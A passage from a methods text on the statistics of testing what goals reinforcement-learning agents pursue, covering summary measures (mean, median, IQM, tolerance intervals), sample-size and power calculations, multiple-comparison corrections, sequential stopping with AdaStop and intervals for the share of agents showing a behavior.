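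The combined rule in *When +1% Is Not Enough* has the opposite bias. It gave no positive results in experiments where there was no improvement, but it also gave none for small gains from three seeds that looked significant in ordinary t-tests. A positive result was impossible with three seeds, so the negative results are not evidence against those gains.

Testing for goals often requires evidence that a difference is absent or small, for example to support the claim that agents ignore the coin. A nonsignificant result isn't enough. Knopov and Shvai use an equivalence test, in which the experimenter decides beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible. With a margin of 0.05, the 90% interval for the average contrast must lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. The five agents'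 90% t interval runs from −0.16 to 0.47, so the results support neither a difference nor its absence.

Their own example compares two ways to train image classifiers, with two runs each. The averages differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. They calculated that a study with two runs per method and that much variation had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

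### Choosing for one environment and two conditions

With fewer than about 20 agents, the t interval on the agents' contrasts is a better default than the percentile bootstrap. Both can fail when the contrasts are skewed or fall into groups, but the bootstrap interval is also too narrow when the contrasts are normally distributed. The experimenter should publish every contrast next to the interval, as *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* does for its four runs, so that readers can tell a shift in all agents from a large change in one. That paper sensibly treats its bootstrap intervals as descriptions of those runs only.

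With 50 or more agents, the two methods usually give similar intervals, but the bootstrap also works for summaries without a simple formula. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* resamples its 50 seeds 50,000 times. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) resamples paired differences from 350 seeds in its small table-based tasks and from 50 seeds in its neural-network experiments. In redesigned mazes such as those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, training 50 agents takes about 33 GPU hours, roughly the same as a single run in the original maze.

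## Which summary should stand for a set of agents?

When agents fall into two groups, their mean may describe neither group well, however precisely a study estimates it. Researchers have proposed several other summaries, mostly for ranking training algorithms across large sets of games, but some of them can hide a minority of agents that pursue a different goal.

### Measures for ranking algorithms

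Suppose an experimenter trains N agents on each of M games, and x_{m,n} is the score of agent n on game m. Because games use different point scales, researchers rescale the scores first. For Atari games, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human player. Agarwal and colleagues discuss six ways to summarize such scores:

- **Mean.** Average the scores on each game, x̄_m = (1/N) Σ_n x_{m,n}, then average the M results.
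- **Median.** Take the middle value of the M game averages, or the average of the two middle values if M is even.
- **Interquartile mean (IQM).** Put all MN scores in one list, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest.
- **Optimality gap.** Calculate (1/MN) Σ max(γ − x_{m,n}, 0), the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero.
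- **Probability of improvement.** To compare algorithm X with algorithm Y on one game, pair each of X's N scores with each of Y's K scores and calculate P(X_m > Y_m) = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_j S(x_i, y_j). S is 1 if X's score is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. Then average over games.
- **Performance profile.** For every threshold τ, plot the share of scores above it, F̂(τ) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_n 1[x_{m,n} > τ], where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

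One extreme score can distort the mean, while the median can miss large changes in many scores. Two algorithms scored above 50 on the Atari game James Bond, where 1 is human level. In an average over 55 games, that one result adds about 0.9, nearly as much as playing every game at human level. The median wouldn't change if an algorithm's scores on almost half the games fell to zero. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise that ignores extreme scores and averages the middle half of the data.

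### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

Agarwal and colleagues based their recommendations on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent may practice each of 26 games for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. The team trained 100 agents per game for each of five published algorithms and scored every agent over 100 test episodes. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from these to see what a study with, say, five runs per game might have reported.

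The medians varied so much that, for at least one pair of algorithms, the published order was probably wrong. They were also biased. One algorithm's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over a competitor.

To see how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement, they compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% gain and 100 runs to detect a 10% gain. With no gain, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. They concluded that medians on this benchmark need about 50 to 100 runs per game, which few research groups can afford.

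The IQM had much narrower intervals and far less bias than the median, and fewer runs were needed to detect the same gains with it. The median depends on the average scores of only one or two games, while with ten runs per game the IQM averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores. But a narrow interval doesn't justify using a summary that measures something other than what the researcher wants to know. On the full-length Atari benchmark, where agents train for far longer, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median and the IQM ranked the algorithms differently.

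No summary can correct the bias that comes from selecting high scores. The published result for one algorithm was its best score from ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm the same way, and it did far better than that published result. An experimenter who saves several versions of an agent during training and reports the one with the clearest preference would introduce the same kind of bias.

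### What a 60% probability of improvement means

Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined results on Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They used ten runs per game to calculate the probability of improvement for pairs of algorithms where researchers had claimed that one was better. Several of the claimed improvements were only 50 to 70% likely. For one pair, the figure was 40 to 50%, so the algorithm claimed to be better scored higher in at most half of the comparisons.

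*RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021), a summary of this work for a wider audience, takes these figures as a sign that some of the improvements could be spurious. A value of 60% means that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one 60% of the time, but it is easily misread as a 60% chance that the improvement is real. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an average lead of 0.36 standard deviations gives 60%, and a lead of 0.74 gives 70%. With enough runs, the interval excludes 50% even for leads this small, so a researcher can be almost certain they are real.

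The probability of improvement also ignores the size of each difference. Of the five agents tested with the coin visible and invisible, only one clearly responded, with a contrast of 0.75. Comparing every visible-coin rate with every invisible-coin rate gives a probability of improvement of 0.72, which a reader would probably take to mean that seeing the coin attracts most agents a little.

### Twenty agents of two kinds

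Suppose an experimenter trains 20 agents on CoinRun and tests them with the coin in random places. Sixteen agents collect the coin at a rate of 0.1 and four at 0.9. The mean is 0.26, while the median and the IQM are both 0.10. The table shows how the three summaries change with the number of agents at 0.9.

| Agents at 0.9 | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
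| 4 of 20 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean rate is 0.26, with a 95% t interval from 0.11 to 0.41, and no agent's rate falls inside that interval. The mean estimates the probability that a newly trained agent will take the coin in one episode. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict how many coins a large number of new agents will collect.

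The median and the IQM describe the majority accurately, but they would have the same values if there were no coin seekers. An interval may not reveal the coin seekers either. The percentile bootstrap interval for the median runs from 0.10 to 0.10, because fewer than one resample in 300 contains the ten coin seekers needed to change the median.

The optimality gap adds no information beyond the mean here. A coin rate can't exceed 1, so with a target of 1 the gap is one minus the mean, or 0.74.

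The IQM also distorts trends. It doesn't change until more than a quarter of the agents seek the coin, and it then rises twice as fast as the mean until three-quarters do. If an experimenter gradually increased the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and the share of coin seekers rose steadily in response, a graph of the IQM would be flat, then steep, then flat again.

(Software may calculate the IQM differently when scores are tied. The formula in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) keeps every score from the first quartile to the third, inclusive. With six coin seekers, the third quartile is 0.9, so this version keeps all 20 agents and gives 0.34 instead of 0.18.)

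Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar distortion in real training runs. They trained small language models to add numbers, with hundreds of seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models and the mean accuracy rose gradually with size, but the most common accuracy jumped suddenly at a certain size, which made it look as if larger models had abruptly acquired the skill.

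In reinforcement learning, too, the mean often describes the distribution of results badly. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents with each of two standard algorithms on 59 simulated movement tasks. About 32% of the resulting distributions passed a test for normality. Some of the others had two peaks, but some may have failed only because they were mildly skewed, which such a test can detect with 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and their scores fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean.

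A band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean leaves out the smaller group whenever agents form two tight groups of unequal size. If the groups are a distance d apart and the smaller one has a share p of the agents, the smaller group lies (1 − p)d from the mean. The standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)), which is less than (1 − p)d for any p below one half. For the 20 agents, the band runs from −0.07 to 0.59 and leaves out all four coin seekers.

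### Should the extremes be dropped?

Patterson and colleagues object to trimming because it can remove the failures a researcher needs to know about. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a moon-landing game, some agents flew off and kept accumulating penalties until the episode was cut short. In a grid world with a cliff, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Trimming these agents would make DQN look more reliable than it is.

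They compare this with research on rats in mazes, where experimenters often exclude animals that perform badly. The experimenters can justify this because they know of genes that impair rats on particular tasks, but nobody has comparable knowledge about training seeds.

They also defend the IQM, noting that its designers meant it for collections of environments, which the designers confirmed in personal communication. Some Atari games are trivial for nearly any algorithm and others are almost impossible, and both kinds can dominate a comparison. Trimming then mostly removes games that don't help distinguish the algorithms. When a test for goals uses only one environment, trimming can only remove agents, so this defense doesn't apply.

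*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to the IQM even across many games, because it eliminates whole tasks instead of statistical anomalies. The IQM pools the scores from all games and drops the lowest quarter, which may include every run on a very hard game. An algorithm could therefore fail completely on several games without the IQM showing how badly.

The choice of summary can change how methods rank. *SUN* (2026), a recent paper on exploration, compares several versions of a rule by which an agent picks its next destination. One version ranked second by the IQM of environment coverage but fifth by the median. It had collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. In one of these, its average coverage score was 0.09, against 0.32 for the main version. The IQM trimmed the collapsed runs, while the median still reflected them because it uses each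 maze's average over all runs. The paper correctly defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance, but anyone planning to use the version that collapsed would want to know about those runs. Readers can find them because the paper also reports the median and the spread for each environment.

Agarwal and colleagues write that no single measure is sufficient, and they suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs for anyone interested in the hardest tasks. In a test for goals, the unusual agents may be at either end of the distribution. The mean is 0.74 for the highest quarter of the 20 agents and 0.10 for the lowest, so reporting both would at least show that the agents differ.

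### Tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to escape a valley. The mean return was about −425. An agent's most likely return was about −450, but some agents scored around −250. If every agent scored either −450 or −250, a mean of −425 would imply that about one in eight scored −250.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean estimates where that −425 lies, and it shrinks toward a single point as the number of agents grows. A tolerance interval estimates where most individual agents lie. The experimenter chooses a share of agents, β, and a confidence level, 1 − α. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the interval should contain at least 90% of all the agents the procedure could train in 95% of studies. Training more agents makes this interval more accurate but never shrinks it to a point. On Mountain Car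 it would have to stretch from one group to the other, however many agents Patterson and colleagues trained.

To construct the interval without assuming a normal distribution, the experimenter sorts the agents' scores and finds the 5th and 95th percentiles. These come from a limited sample, so the experimenter moves both limits outward by an amount calculated from the binomial distribution. With few agents, the limits soon reach the lowest and highest observed scores and can go no further. The confidence that the full range of n agents covers at least a share β of the population is

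1 − βⁿ − n(1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that none, or only one, of n agents falls in a given part of the distribution that holds a share 1 − β. For 90% coverage, the range of five agents gives only 8% confidence, and the range of 20 agents gives 61%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 agents. Higher coverage requires more agents for the same confidence. SigmaZone's software documentation, *nonparametric method*, gives the example of 25 observations, whose range covers 95% of a population with about 35.8% confidence.

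For the 20 coin-game agents, the widest possible tolerance interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. This is much more informative than an IQM of 0.10, because it shows that some agents behave very differently from others. But 20 agents spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 would have the same interval, so a tolerance interval doesn't show whether the agents form groups.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals needlessly complicated for describing variation. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a percentage of the possible range of scores. For the 20 agents, this is 80%. They also suggest highlighting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The distance is easy to understand, but it can miss a small minority of agents. If only one of the 20 agents scored 0.9, the 95th percentile would be 0.14 under the usual interpolation, and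 the distance would drop from 80% to 4%.

### Showing every agent

With 20 agents, the experimenter can plot 20 dots, one for each agent's rate or contrast. This takes no more space than a bar with an interval, and it makes the two groups easy to see. Adding a second axis for capability, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did for their maze agents, also separates agents with no preference from agents that can't navigate.

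With hundreds of agents, a histogram or a performance profile is easier to read. For the 20 agents, the profile starts at 100%, drops to 20% at a rate of 0.1, stays there until 0.9 and then falls to zero. The flat stretch spans the gap between the groups, and its height is the share of coin seekers. The median is the rate at which the profile crosses 50%, and the mean is the area beneath the profile, 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

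Profiles designed for benchmarks need two changes when the question is about goals. Benchmark profiles pool all the games, so a flat stretch at 20% could mean that a fifth of the runs succeed on every game or that every run succeeds on a fifth of the games. A separate profile for each environment avoids this ambiguity. If the same agents play with the coin visible and invisible, plotting the profile of their contrasts is better than plotting one profile per condition, which doesn't show which agents changed.

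Tanaka and Mahmood object that a separate profile for each combination of algorithm and task soon becomes unmanageable, since their own study would have needed more than 100. Their objection is fair for benchmarks, but most tests for goals involve only a few environments and conditions.

### The share above a fixed threshold

Readers will still want a number they can quote or compare with another study. When agents behave in qualitatively different ways, the most useful number is usually the share of agents whose rate or contrast exceeds a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues propose a version of this for Atari, the share of runs that score above an average human. In the invented case, 4 out of 20 agents (20%) exceed any threshold from 0.1 to just below 0.9.

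Real agents are seldom separated this neatly, so the share usually depends on the threshold. An experimenter who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the value that gives the most striking share. Fixing it before the test prevents this, and also publishing the profile lets readers check whether a different threshold would have changed the conclusion.

The share of agents above the threshold doesn't show how strongly those agents exhibit the behavior, so Zhao and colleagues report both the share of their addition models with accuracy above 20% and the mean accuracy of that group. Together, these show whether an average rose because more runs succeeded or because the successful runs became more accurate. For the 20 agents, the equivalent is "20% seek the coin, and those take it at an average rate of 0.9".

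A share needs an interval too. The simplest formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when all agents behave alike, because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of agents. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses this interval to estimate the probability that a new training seed produces an agent that reaches the second phase of a task in most of its test episodes. The interval runs from 92.9% to 100% if all 50 agents do, and from 0% to 7.1% if none do.

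If four of 20 agents are coin seekers, the interval runs from 8% to 42%. The experimenter can be fairly sure that coin seekers are a minority, but can't say whether this training produces one in 12 agents or two in five. If one of five agents is a coin seeker, the observed share is also 20%, but the interval runs from 4% to 62%.

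## How many training runs are needed?

Detecting an average difference of 20 percentage points between two test conditions takes about 20 training runs if the difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across agents. With the same standard deviation, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 73 runs. Claims about the share of agents that behave a certain way often require more runs. To have a good chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one agent in 500, an experimenter needs about 1,500 runs.

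### The formula for an average contrast

Suppose n agents each play in both conditions, and their measured contrasts have variance V. The mean contrast then has a standard error of √(V/n). With many agents, the number needed for 80% power, the conventional target, follows in three steps:

- The result is significant at the 5% level if the mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- If the true average contrast is δ, the observed mean exceeds δ − 0.84 standard errors in 80% of studies, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above that point.
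- Power is therefore 80% when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

Substituting √(V/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ²

With a standard deviation of 0.30, V is 0.09. Detecting a 20-point difference then takes 18 runs (17.7 rounded up), and detecting a 10-point difference takes 71, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Using the t multiplier in place of 1.96, which is slightly smaller, adds about two runs, for totals of 20 and 73. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the number of runs by about a third.

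A standard deviation of 0.30 is realistic if agents fall into groups. In the earlier example, one agent in five is a coin seeker with a contrast of 0.75, so the standard deviation is 0.75 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.30. The average contrast in that example is 0.15, for which the formula gives 32 runs.

These contrasts are far from normally distributed, but the power can be calculated exactly. If k of n agents seek the coin and the rest have contrasts of zero, the t-statistic is √(k(n − 1)/(n − k)). For any n of at least five, this passes the 5% threshold only if k is at least four. A sample of 32 agents contains at least four coin seekers 91% of the time, so the formula slightly underestimates the power here. A sample of five contains that many less than 1% of the time.

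### What a pilot study can get wrong

The formula requires a value for V before the experiment starts. Experimenters can estimate it with a pilot study, by training a few agents and measuring the spread of their scores. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues do this for the two ways of adding randomness that they had compared inconclusively with five runs each. They calculate that if the pilot's standard deviations and its difference of 1,382 points were the true values, five runs per variant would miss the difference 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, they found a significant difference of 1,633 points.

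The power calculation is for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and so needs less evidence to reach significance. But the pilot's reported p-value of 0.1 is two-sided. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, and would need 13 runs per variant for 80% power.

An error in the pilot's estimate of the spread matters even more, because the number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation. In another example, Colas and colleagues want to detect a difference of 0.9 when the true standard deviation is 1, which requires 17 runs per group. If a pilot puts the standard deviation at 0.6, the calculation gives only 7, and the resulting study would detect the difference less than half the time. With normally distributed scores, about one in six pilots with five runs gives an estimate of 0.6 or lower.

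For the 20-point contrast, the formula gives 18 runs, but estimating V from a five-run pilot would give anywhere from 3 to 50 in 95% of cases. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. Twenty pilot runs narrow the range to between 9 and 31, but the pilot is then larger than the 18-run study it is used to plan. The experimenter can avoid most of this waste by using the first runs only to estimate V, without looking at the average contrast, and then keeping them in the final sample. This raises the false positive rate only slightly.

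With ten pilot runs, multiplying the estimated variance by 1.67 gives a value at least as large as the true variance in 80% of pilots, provided the contrasts are normally distributed. This correction doesn't help if the pilot happens to contain no coin seekers, because the estimate then reflects only evaluation noise and the formula gives a sample size of one run.

A safer method, which needs no pilot, is to assume the largest possible variance. If every contrast lies between a and b, the variance can't exceed (b − a)²/4, which it reaches when half the agents are at each end. For contrasts between 0 and 0.75, this limit is 0.14, so 28 runs are enough to detect an average contrast of 20 points, or 30 with the t correction.

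### Separate groups and the textbook numbers

Comparing two training procedures requires a separate group of runs for each. Both group means vary, so each group needs 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation within a group and δ is the difference to be detected. With the t correction, this gives the textbook figures of 64, 17 and 6 runs per group for differences of half, one and two standard deviations.

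In their *Hitchhiker's Guide*, Colas and colleagues recommend somewhat different numbers, based on simulations.

| Difference in standard deviations | Textbook runs per group | Recommended by Colas and colleagues | Power in their simulations, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | about 100 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 |
| 1 | 17 | about 20 | 56% with 10 runs, 87% with 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 to 10 | 79% with 5 runs, 99% with 10 |

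The simulated powers agree with the textbook formula. The recommendations differ mainly because the simulations included no sample sizes between 50 and 100, so 100 was the first size to exceed 80% power for the smallest difference. An experimenter who used 100 would train about 70 more agents than necessary across the two groups.

The guide says in one place that detecting a difference of two standard deviations takes "a bit more than 10" runs, although its own table shows 99% power with 10. It also says that a real pair of algorithms that differed by 0.93 standard deviations needs 10 to 15 runs each. The formula and the guide's simulations with normal data both give about 20, so 20 is the safer number.

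A rule of thumb can't replace this calculation. In the lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, Sigaud advises that 15 seeds are generally sufficient. With 15 runs per group, a comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. If 15 agents each play in both conditions and their contrasts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the smallest average contrast detectable with 80% power is about 23 points.

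### What each added run buys

*CRAX* uses its fast simulator to measure how quickly 95% intervals narrow as seeds are added. Averaged over methods and tasks, half the interval's width fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell slowly. The paper settles on ten seeds, which gave about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth bring little benefit on most tasks. But much of the early narrowing of the confidence interval comes from the t multiplier, which falls from 12.7 with two runs to 2.8 with five. Going from five runs to 20 still makes a typical t interval about 60% narrower. Whether that is worth the extra runs depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect.

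The table shows this for paired contrasts with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Runs | Typical 95% interval | Power for a 20-point contrast | Power for a 10-point contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 37 points | 21% | 9% |
| 10 | ± 21 points | 47% | 16% |
| 20 | ± 14 points | 81% | 29% |
| 50 | ± 9 points | over 99% | 64% |
| 100 | ± 6 points | over 99% | 91% |

Most published studies fall near the top of this table. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers at a leading conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used a common set of simulated movement tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

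### Splitting a budget between runs and episodes

Testing each agent on more episodes reduces evaluation noise but leaves less compute for additional agents. Let c_T be the compute used by one training run and c_E the compute used to test an agent on one level in both conditions. With n agents tested on m levels each, the total compute is n(c_T + m c_E). The variance of the mean contrast is (σ_d² + σ_e²/m)/n, where σ_d² is the variance of agents' true contrasts and σ_e² is the variance of the noise from one level.

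For a fixed budget, the best m minimizes the product of these two expressions, in which n cancels:

(c_T + m c_E)(σ_d² + σ_e²/m) = c_T σ_d² + c_E σ_e² + m c_E σ_d² + c_T σ_e²/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(c_T/c_E) × (σ_e²/σ_d²)]

In the coin example, σ_d² is 0.09 and σ_e² is about 0.2. If a training run takes 10,000 times as much compute as testing on one level, the best m is about 150. Testing then adds 1.5% to the compute for each agent, and noise adds 1.5% to the variance. These two percentages are always equal at the best m.

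The exact value of m hardly matters. Using 75 or 300 levels instead of 150 lowers the study's efficiency by less than 1%, while using 1,000 wastes about 7% of the budget and using ten wastes about 16%. If training an agent uses only 100 times as much of the budget as testing it on one level, the best m falls to about 15.

Under the formula, the best number of test levels per agent is higher when agents are more alike. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, the variance between the memoryless agents is 0.0032, while the variance between episodes within an agent is about 0.15. With the same 10,000-to-1 cost ratio, the best number of levels for estimating their success rate on a fixed set of levels would be about 680.

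### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real effect and tends to overstate any effect it detects. Suppose the contrast has a true mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 30 across agents, and a study tests ten agents. The observed mean typically has to exceed 21 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true value. On average, significant results from such studies would overstate the contrast by a factor of about 2.3.

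Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating this exaggeration along with the power. They start from a plausible true effect D, taken from evidence outside the study, and the standard error s of the estimate. If the estimate is normally distributed and D is positive, then

power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The first term is the probability of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the probability of one in the wrong direction. The second term divided by the sum is the Type S (sign) error rate, the chance that a significant result points the wrong way. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by D.

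At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors below about 10%.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey that found a statistically significant difference of 17 percentage points in women's voting preferences between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. But overall support for the president had varied by only 7 points during the whole campaign, so they consider 2 points a generous guess for the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power. A significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would overstate the difference almost tenfold on average.

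This is also a reason not to plan a study around the difference found in a small pilot, as Colas and colleagues did with their 1,382 points. It did no harm in their case, because the larger sample showed an even bigger difference. But experimenters usually follow up the pilots that look promising, and those are more likely to overestimate the effect.

Gelman and Carlin also object to planning around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller. This seems less of a problem in a test for goals. If a contrast below 10 points wouldn't change anyone's view of what the agent pursues, it is acceptable for a study to miss it. But it would be a mistake to take a significant result as evidence that the true contrast is at least 10 points.

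Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, recommends Type M and Type S error calculations to others but would not typically use them directly, because they still summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, given how forcefully the original paper recommends the calculations. This is a fair complaint about the recommendation, but selecting results for significance still inflates the estimated effects, whether or not anyone calculates by how much. Experimenters can avoid this problem by reporting every contrast they measured with its interval, significant or not.

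### Several test conditions

Once an experimenter has trained a set of agents, testing them in more conditions takes little extra compute. The experimenter might move the coin, hide it, recolor it, remove the wall and flip the level. If none of these five changes had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

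The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each of the five at 0.05/5 = 0.01. Holm's correction, which dates from 1979, gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

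With p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the smallest is significant under the Bonferroni correction. Under the Holm correction, 0.011 is also significant because it is below 0.0125, but testing stops at 0.020, which is above 0.0167.

The looser limits still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose j of the five changes have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these j, all j are still in the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/j. A false positive therefore requires at least one of j p-values to fall below 0.05/j, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tests don't need to be independent, which matters because the same agents play in every condition.

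An experimenter should plan for the strictest limit. Testing at 0.01 instead of 0.05 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 2.58, which raises the number of runs by about half. The 20-point contrast then needs 27 runs before the t correction. The sign-flip test needs at least eight agents to reach 0.01, however consistent their contrasts are.

### Stopping early with AdaStop

An experimenter could decide the number of runs along the way, by training five agents, testing for a difference, and training five more if the result isn't significant. Without a correction for repeated testing, this produces too many false positives, because each test is another chance for one. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

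AdaStop corrects for the repeated looks. For a comparison of two training procedures, the experimenter chooses the number of runs per batch, N, the maximum number of batches, K, and the total error rate α. The test then works like this:

1. Train N agents with each procedure and calculate the difference between their total scores.
2. Shuffle the procedure labels within the batch in every possible way, and find the difference that at most a share α/K of the shuffles exceed.
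3. If the real difference is beyond this limit, stop and report a difference.
4. Otherwise, train another N agents per procedure and repeat the test on all the data, shuffling within each batch. Shuffles that would already have led to an earlier stop no longer count.
5. Stop without a finding after K batches.

Each look adds at most α/K to the error rate, so all K looks together add at most α. To compare more than two procedures, Mathieu and colleagues apply the limit to the largest difference among all pairs, then remove that pair and repeat. Like Holm's method, this is less strict than Bonferroni, and it also accounts for how the comparisons are related.

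Mathieu and colleagues used up to 30 runs per algorithm to compare SAC, a standard algorithm for movement tasks, with three others. On a running task, five runs each were enough to distinguish SAC from one of the three, PPO. On a hopping task, ten runs each distinguished SAC from the other two, but SAC and PPO still didn't differ significantly after 30. Mathieu and colleagues report that SAC and PPO perform equally on this task. That conclusion is too strong, because in simulations by Colas and colleagues, 30 runs per group detected a difference of half a standard deviation only about 48% of the time.

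The possible savings depend on the number of runs per batch (N) and the number of batches (K). With two procedures, five runs of each per batch and six batches, the p-value limit at the first look is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. The test can therefore stop after one batch only if every agent from one procedure outscores every agent from the other. With four runs of each per batch, it couldn't stop at the first look.

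Mathieu and colleagues note that, with small samples, the test guarantees the error rate only for the hypothesis that both procedures produce the same distribution of scores. If two procedures have equal averages but different spreads, the test could therefore falsely find that their averages differ more often than α. They advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30, although the test often stops sooner.

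AdaStop compares separately trained groups. For one set of agents in two conditions, an experimenter could apply the same error budget to the sign-flip test. With six batches of five agents, the test could not find a significant difference after the first batch, because the smallest possible p-value with five agents is 0.0625. It could after the second, because the p-value with ten agents can be as low as 0.002. Early stopping also exaggerates effects, because a study is most likely to stop early when chance has made the difference look large. An estimate from a study that stopped early at ten runs therefore needs more caution than one from a study planned with ten runs from the start.

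### The share of agents

Counting the agents that show a behavior is simpler than averaging contrasts, but exceptions can be more common than people tend to expect even when a small sample contains none. If a share p of all agents shows the behavior, the chance that all n agents in a sample show it is pⁿ. If all n do, the lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval for p is 0.025^(1/n), the value at which this chance is 2.5%. If none do, the largest p still compatible with the result at the one-sided 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

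| Runs | All show it: exact lower limit | All show it: Wilson lower limit | None show it: upper limit (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 45% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 26% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 14% |
| 50 | 93% | 93% | 6% |

If five out of five agents run past the coin, about half of all agents trained this way might still seek it. If none of ten agents seeks the coin, as many as one in four might. The Wilson interval is narrower than the exact interval when there are very few runs, but the two agree closely from 20 runs upward.

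To support the claim that at least 80% of agents run past the coin, an experimenter needs 17 training runs in which every agent does so, or 26 with one exception. Even if the true share is 90%, the chance that all 17 agents run past the coin is 17%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the share exceeds 80%, the experimenter would need roughly 110 runs if the true share is 90%, or about 40 if it is 95%.

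Comparing shares also takes many runs. An experimenter needs about 80 runs of each training procedure to detect that one produces coin seekers 20% of the time and the other 40% of the time.

The analysis has to count agents rather than pooled episodes, because the share of episodes that succeed can differ from the share of agents that usually succeed. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the standard learning method reached the second phase of the gene-therapy task in 42.2% of all test episodes, but 25 of its 50 agents (50%) reached it in most of their episodes. The 95% Wilson interval for that share of agents is 37% to 63%.

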